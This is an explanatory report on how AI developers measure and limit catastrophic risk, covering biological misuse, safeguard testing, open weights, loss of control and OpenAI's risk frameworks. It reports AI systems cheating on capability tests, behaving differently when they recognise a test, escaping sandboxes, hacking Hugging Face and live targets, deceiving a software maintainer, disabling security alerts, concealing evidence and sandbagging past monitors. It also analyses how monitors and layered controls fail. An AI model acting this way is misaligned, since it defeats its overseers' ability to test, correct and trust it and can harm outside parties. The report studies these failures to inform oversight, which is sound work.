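Even if we knew how much AI improves laboratory skills, most of the other steps leading to a catastrophe would remain uncertain. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. This raised the median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the expected risk, perhaps because the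 forecast included accidental leaks and depended on whether anybody would attempt an attack. Before the forecasters saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. An organisation with a threshold of 0.1% couldn't tell from these forecasts whether the risk exceeded it.

### How developers test safeguards

Most of this evidence concerns inherent risk. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers, and Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI. To estimate residual risk, Murray and colleagues would also multiply by the probability that an attacker gets this access. They left this factor out because they thought determined attackers could already get most of what they wanted.

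Developers try to lower that probability in several ways.

| Safeguard | How developers can test it | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: the model declines dangerous requests | Send dangerous requests and count the refusals, then send similar harmless ones and count the needless refusals | How the model responds to requests unlike those in the test |
| Classifiers: separate AI systems check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Count misses and false alarms on examples that experts have labelled, and pay outsiders to look for gaps | What a more skilled or patient attacker would find |
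| Vetted access: only approved users get the most sensitive capabilities | Audit the identity checks and the records of use | How many approved users mean harm or let somebody else use their account |
| Staged release: a small group gets the model first | Look for misuse before letting more people in | Misuse too rare to show up in a small group |

A good test score can be hard to translate into risk. Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 requests a day, and staff who review them will find that only about 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would probably miss more dangerous requests.

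The 95% is also a rate per request, not per person. If somebody made 20 dangerous requests and the classifier had an independent 95% chance of catching each one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through. The developer can reduce this chance by closing accounts after repeated blocks, but a test that counts single requests would not measure that benefit.

A staged release can miss rare misuse because the first group of users is small. If 10,000 people use a model and none misuses it, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of misuse. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 30,000 people misusing it. Early users may also be more trustworthy than the public, especially if the developer picked them.

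Some evidence suggests that safeguards have let useful help through. Zhang and colleagues found their large effect on computer-based biology tasks despite the safeguards on existing models. This doesn't show how much harder the safeguards make an attack, which probably depends on the attacker. A classifier might stop nearly every novice but hardly slow down a skilled group. If skilled groups account for most of the catastrophic risk, the classifier's average success rate would greatly overstate how much it reduces that risk.

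Several developers have added safeguards before they could measure the risks well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they released models with extra protection because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. METR supports acting early because classifiers for these risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. Early use also lets developers find and reduce false alarms, which matter more as scientists come to rely on AI.

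Other safeguards work outside the model. The research organisation RAND warns that no single measure can stop somebody from trying to develop a weapon with AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends combining restricted access with screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence. An attacker who got past a classifier might still fail to buy the materials. Combining measures helps most if they fail independently. Screening would also work against an attacker who used a model without safeguards.

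### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anybody who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, update a classifier or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which has benefits such as letting researchers study the model closely and letting companies use it without sending their data to anyone.

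Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't delete the copies, see how people use them or vet the users. Classifiers on the developer's servers don't protect copies that run elsewhere, and users can retrain a model so that it no longer refuses. A staged release also ends when the weights become public. METR's proposal to run trials twice a year depends on the developer keeping this control. It might be tolerable to run a closed model at a somewhat higher risk for a few months, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial goes badly. After an open release, a bad result would come too late for the developer to do that.

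A developer should therefore base the decision to publish an open model mainly on its inherent risk, and make that decision before anybody has seen how the public uses the model. After publication, only measures outside the model, such as screening orders for dangerous materials, would reduce the risk.

Open models also limit what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. If an open model matches a closed one after six months, the closed model's safeguards can keep that capability from most attackers for about that long. The delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in six months, but preparing for a new disease would often take longer, so the same delay may help more against cyber attacks than against biological ones.

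Once a capable open model exists, the next developer can argue that its own model adds little risk. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 for this reason. If the baseline shifts with each release, ten releases that each add 10% would raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers could avoid it by measuring every release against the risk at one fixed date. The Forum is concerned that this could hold back developers who follow the rule while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

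## How well can loss of control of AI be measured and reduced?

Catastrophic loss of control of AI has no base rate, or record of how often it happens, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. Researchers also can't start by counting criminals, as they can when estimating the risk of misuse, because the danger comes from the AI system itself. Developers instead measure what models can do, how they behave in tests, and what has already gone wrong.

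### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose we count each year in which companies use capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, as one trial. After three years without a catastrophe, the formula for failure-free trials lets us say with 95% confidence only that the chance of one is below 63% a year. Even that claim is too strong, because the models became much more capable over those three years.

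A loss-of-control catastrophe happens only if a model is able to evade control and disposed to do so in some situation it meets, and the safeguards fail before people can stop it. Each of the usual indicators covers only part of this.

| Indicator | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The longest software task a model can usually complete | Whether it would use that ability against its developer's wishes |
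| Propensity | How often it ignores a warning in a test | Whether it behaves the same way outside the test |
| Incidents | How often agents exceed their authority | How many cases nobody noticed, and how close any came to a catastrophe |

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described the company's measurements as proxies. Alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend, and nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

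### One model with three scores

METR (2026) thinks models' limited capability currently does more than their alignment to limit the risk of catastrophic loss of control. If so, a developer could set a capability threshold and not worry much about a model's aims until the model got close to that threshold. But METR had trouble measuring capability when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

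METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

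| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. By the first method, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate and its entire range are below that threshold. By the second, the model is probably above it, but the range runs from about a quarter of the threshold to more than five years of full-time work. By the third, the model is far above it. METR considers none of these figures robust.

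The scores don't even rank the model reliably. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its stronger Claude Mythos. The highest figure is more than 20 times as long.

Scoring cheating as failure could make a model look safer than it is, because the ability to get round restrictions is part of the danger in loss of control. This scoring makes more sense for predicting how well a model does honest work. If a model never cheats, all three methods give the same answer. The indicator therefore works best for models that can't find the loopholes, which are the models people worry about least.

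METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it replaces the indicator with expert judgement based partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

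### When a model recognises the test

Propensity tests have a different weakness. An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and a pass is then weak evidence that the model is safe.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model doesn't recognise the test and passes only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the developer's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model does recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass reduces the estimate only to 9.6%. Repeating the test a hundred times may not help, because the model could recognise it every time.

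Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. One test measured whether models respected warnings, and its results were compared with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in that test than in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

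The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

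A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The scores still help rank models, since OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But a developer that limits how often its model may ignore warnings needs to know how often the model does so in real use.

The study was small, its tests only approximately matched real cases, and it concerned fairly ordinary warnings. A model that was hiding its aims would have a reason to behave well in tests, so the results shouldn't reassure anybody about that case. Realistic tests will probably get harder to build. OpenAI reports that newer models are better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

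### Fewer faults could be bad news

For most indicators in a risk appetite statement, fewer faults are better, but METR warns that this may not hold for AI. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, reasoning that a model secretly seeking power would probably have revealed itself too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, it might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection.

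To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know a lot about how the developer trained the model. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, since penalties could teach them to hide their intentions. A limit on the number of observed faults could make matters worse if developers met it by training away the visible faults.

OpenAI also watches how models behave in training and in real use, and has AI "auditor" agents search for misbehaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong, their results are better evidence that a behaviour is possible than of how common it is. Observing real use gives a better estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, but very rare failures may take a long time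 to appear, and monitors miss some of them. When a safeguard blocks an action, observers also can't see what the model would have done next.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI gives its account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

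Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

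The overall rate of 8% combines results from very different models. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These rates come from tests in which AISI allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, safeguards that the public can't turn off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

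The ten runs weren't independent either, so they provide less evidence than ten separate cases would. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. AISI also isn't sure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, so the uncertainty about test awareness applies to incidents too.

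Neither case was a full loss of control, because people could still shut the agents down. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and for about three days nobody stopped the agents because nobody knew about those actions.

### From precursor to catastrophe

Safety engineers learn a lot from precursors, events that could have become disasters but didn't. If a nuclear reactor loses outside power and its generators start normally, engineers can use an event tree to estimate how likely a disaster was.

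There is no comparable tree for AI. An agent that breaks into a company would still have to do several other things before it caused a catastrophe, such as avoid shutdown, obtain enough computing power and gain some means of doing great harm. Nobody has a measured probability for these steps, or a complete list of them. The calculation would be:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

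Suppose there are 100 precursors a year. If 1 in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the annual chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 10, but if 1 in 10 million does, it is 1 in 100,000. Both rates are invented, and the incidents of 2026 give hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. Those incidents are evidence against the idea that models would never deceive real people unless instructed to. AISI had regarded such deception as largely theoretical until recently.

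Even the number of precursors is uncertain, because it depends on who looks and what they count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations disclosed new cases on the same day in August. Some of the increase probably came from people checking their records after the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That count is an allegation, and under a stricter definition it could be zero.

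### Putting a number or a word on the risk

Some people have tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends in people losing control of the Earth. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted the first nuclear test after putting the chance of a runaway reaction at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. In 2025 Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%.

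He and his co-authors had studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). When the gap in skill was large, supervision worked about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three other games. This is some evidence that supervising a much stronger system is difficult. But estimating the probability of losing control of AI from these results requires many more assumptions, and people who reject any of them can arrive at a much lower figure.

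Surveys give lower but still high figures. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was, in the long term, to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as any settled opinion did.

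These estimates differ, but all of them are far above a threshold of, for example, 1 in 1,000. That does not show that a particular model would exceed the threshold, because the estimates concern the whole future of AI, whereas a developer has to decide whether to train or release one model. A person could believe there is a 10% chance of eventual catastrophe and still think this year's model adds almost nothing to it.

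Anthropic has used words rather than numbers to describe the risk from individual models. In its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, it described the risk from misalignment as "very low" earlier in 2026 and later as "low". The change suggests that the company thought the risk had gone up, but readers can't tell by how much. The risk would have risen a hundredfold if "very low" meant 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, but the same words could also describe a doubling.

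### Four layers of protection

Developers can reduce the risk even though they can't measure it well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection and said the company cannot yet fully rely on the first, alignment.

| Layer | What it is for | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful | Tests may not predict behaviour in real use |
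| Sandboxing | Limits what the model can reach | Agents got past isolation controls in July and again in September |
| Blocking safeguards | Stop particular actions, such as sending sensitive data to an unauthorised destination | Developers have to anticipate the action |
| Monitoring | Detects suspicious behaviour so that people or other systems can respond | Monitors miss some misbehaviour |

The September failure happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls. A model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The incident is evidence that a sandbox can fail and that people could still intervene.

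Some properties of these safeguards are easy to measure. OpenAI says that its new "Control Room" can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, and an auditor could test that figure with a drill. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. In August, Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's monitoring was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. But neither figure includes the time it takes to notice a problem, which in AISI's case was days, even though shutting down took less than an hour.

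The layers also aren't equally strong at every stage. During training, OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet. Employees who later use a model for their own work may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. The sandbox then restricts the model less, and the company relies more on the other three layers.

### When layers fail together

Suppose each of those three layers fails to stop a dangerous attempt 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is:

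1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three layers at once. All three then fail together from that cause in 1/10 × 1/100 of attempts, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that all three fail from separate causes is less than 1 in a million, so it hardly affects the total.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three layers fail |
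|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if the layers share only a tenth of their failures, the risk is about a thousand times higher than multiplying their failure rates suggests. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per attempt, so the developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause. At that risk, 1,000 dangerous attempts a year would give about a 63% chance of at least one complete failure, compared with 0.1% if the layers were independent.

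The 1 in 100 and the tenth are both invented, but shared causes are likely because the same model is trying to get past every layer. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. This one misunderstanding was a failure of both alignment and monitoring, and the agent needn't have had any hostile aim. METR also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so copies that monitor each other may fail together too.

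Outside assessors have begun to examine some of these weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

- OpenAI's training didn't encourage it.
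- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, researchers might miss subversion both in tests and in internal use, so all three claims could fail for the same reason.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide limit on AI capabilities should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A developer could apply such a limit without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it would need a way to tell whether its monitors were missing anything.

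## Which catastrophic risks do AI developers' policies cover, and what limits do they set?

Most leading AI developers publish a policy on catastrophic risk. These policies mostly set limits as capability thresholds, and the developer promises safeguards for any model that reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of the policies share, including conditions for halting development and a process for updating the policy. None of the policies discussed below gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. They differ mainly in which risks they include. OpenAI's policy is the clearest example of this difference because it made measurability a condition for tracking a risk.

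### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates capabilities the company tracks from those it only researches. OpenAI tests its models for the tracked capabilities before release and prepares safeguards in advance. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria (the examples of failure are illustrative).

| Test | What OpenAI has to find | A risk that would fail |
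|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from frontier AI to severe harm | A disaster that nobody can explain how AI would cause |
| Measurable | Evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | A danger that depends on a skill nobody knows how to test |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | A wave of fraud that costs $10 billion |
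| Net new | An outcome that the tools of about 2021 could not produce at the same scale, for the same cost and for the same attacker | A crime that was just as cheap and easy in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody could feasibly put right | Slow damage that people could still reverse |

A risk meets OpenAI's test for "measurable" if the company has an indicator of it, such as how well a model answers questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack. Biological risk therefore passes, even though forecasters disagree widely about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak.

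Under the last test, OpenAI has more reason to track a risk if nobody could repair the harm. This almost reverses the idea that a risk should be mitigable before an organisation sets an appetite for it. None of the five tests depends on whether safeguards would prevent the harm, and in 2025 OpenAI tracked some capabilities for which it had not yet specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is also much higher than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's law. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under that law but not "severe" under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI says that other parts of its safety work cover smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high to give the worst risks the attention they deserve.

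Three kinds of capability passed all five tests: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

### Risks that OpenAI researches but doesn't track

Another five became "research categories".

| Research category | The worry | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyber attack, without human direction | If the model also reaches a threshold in a tracked category, report on safeguards against misalignment |
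| Sandbagging | A model does worse in safety tests than it could in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources | Turn this into a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages its protections | If the model also reaches a threshold in a tracked category, show that the safeguards withstand this |
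| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps somebody to develop such a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI says it keeps a risk in this group either because the capability needs more research before anybody can measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. For all risks in the group, OpenAI promised to work out how the harm might happen, develop better measurements, and publish summaries where feasible. It set no thresholds for these risks, so a bad result on one would not by itself require OpenAI to hold back a model.

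Four of the five research categories concern a model that people might fail to control or to test properly. OpenAI's 2023 framework included self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication in one tracked category, "model autonomy". The 2025 version kept tracking self-improvement but moved the other two to research, because OpenAI thought it had not yet worked out well enough how they could cause harm. The stricter criteria for tracking a risk therefore reduced the framework's coverage of loss of control.

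However, the responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards take effect if a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category. This is a reasonable way to handle a risk that is hard to measure, because developers can use a good indicator of one danger to decide when to take precautions against another. It would fail if a model became dangerous through autonomy alone before it became especially good at biology, hacking or AI research.

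Nuclear weapons are a very severe risk, but they do not qualify under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with nuclear weapons, and checks how well the models refuse.

OpenAI removed persuasion, previously a tracked category, from its framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, without specifying which one it failed, and that usage policies and investigations of misuse would deal with the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. thezvi agreed that society has to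 respond to many of the problems with persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
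| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

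OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High under its framework. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, and the framework told it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI thinks such rapid progress could overwhelm its methods of oversight, so it could spend months in the dangerous period before this indicator confirmed it. OpenAI could sooner observe another of the framework's indicators, an AI agent with superhuman research ability.

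The main standard for safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". An executive who considers a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe sufficiently small and another who insists on 1 in 100,000 could both sincerely claim to be following the framework.

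Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said that wording in its framework was ambiguous. The entry for High cyber capability, for example, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but says the danger from misalignment arises when the model also has long-range autonomy. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a model without that autonomy needs the safeguards.

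### A second framework for loss of control and manipulation

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But the newer document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had mostly left out of its tracked categories the year before.

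OpenAI gives three tiers for loss of control, which combine a model's ability with its talent for avoiding oversight.

| Tier | Ability | Avoiding oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not at the level of an expert | Deceives people only in narrow tests that heavily prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning |
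| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is so stealthy that monitors can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Ordinary monitoring may not detect a model stealthy enough to belong in tier 3, so OpenAI might have to place a model there without having caught it doing anything wrong.

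OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model's residual risk is above "acceptable levels", it will not deploy the model without more mitigation. But it doesn't publish a maximum for any of these risks, so an outsider can't tell from the exploratory tiers when OpenAI would have to stop.

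OpenAI describes no capability levels for manipulation. It is still working out how to assess this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That seems reasonable for a network of fake accounts, which investigators can find and close. Monitoring would be less useful if a campaign had already changed the result of an election.

OpenAI can include a risk in its public framework before it has a settled way to measure that risk, but it sets a firm capability threshold only when it considers the measurements mature.

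### GPT-6 Astra and the "cannot rule out" rule

Even for cyber attacks, where OpenAI has firm thresholds, tests don't always show whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI has treated a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". The developer therefore needs good evidence that there is no breach, whereas an ordinary limit has no effect until somebody shows that there is one. As with the haulage firm that compares the upper end of its range with the limit, more uncertainty leads to more caution.

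On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. The finding was preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

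| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models it meant to release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned run of this training, after putting new security requirements in place |
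| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra, with limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities |

The pauses were partly due to Astra and partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The rule therefore delayed work and raised computing costs before OpenAI had proof that Astra was over the threshold.

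The proof came about three weeks later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

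If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, work on Astra would have continued for another 25 days under weaker controls. The early warning was correct in this case, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the rule gives false alarms.

OpenAI then decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In a set of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many got past Astra. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These tests left out the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so they don't measure the residual risk to the public.

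OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities. Reaching the highest threshold therefore delayed the release by a few weeks and restricted it, but did not prevent it.

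Other findings about Astra had no comparable threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These abilities fall under sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which are both research categories.

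OpenAI found some reassurance in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the flags are harder to interpret if Astra has also become better at avoiding them. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and would keep investigating. Astra's cyber results had led to a formal designation and extra restrictions, but there was no High or Critical level for the results on monitoring.

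The "cannot rule out" rule wouldn't work for these risks without a threshold that specifies an ability. A developer can almost never rule out that a model could ever undermine some safeguard, so it would have to treat every model as dangerous. With a threshold such as "can hide sabotage from the monitors for a week", testers would at least know what they had to rule out.

The rule also becomes less useful once a model reaches the highest level. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and also rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A model ten times as dangerous would get the same rating. A risk matrix has the same weakness when its top band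 has no upper limit.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

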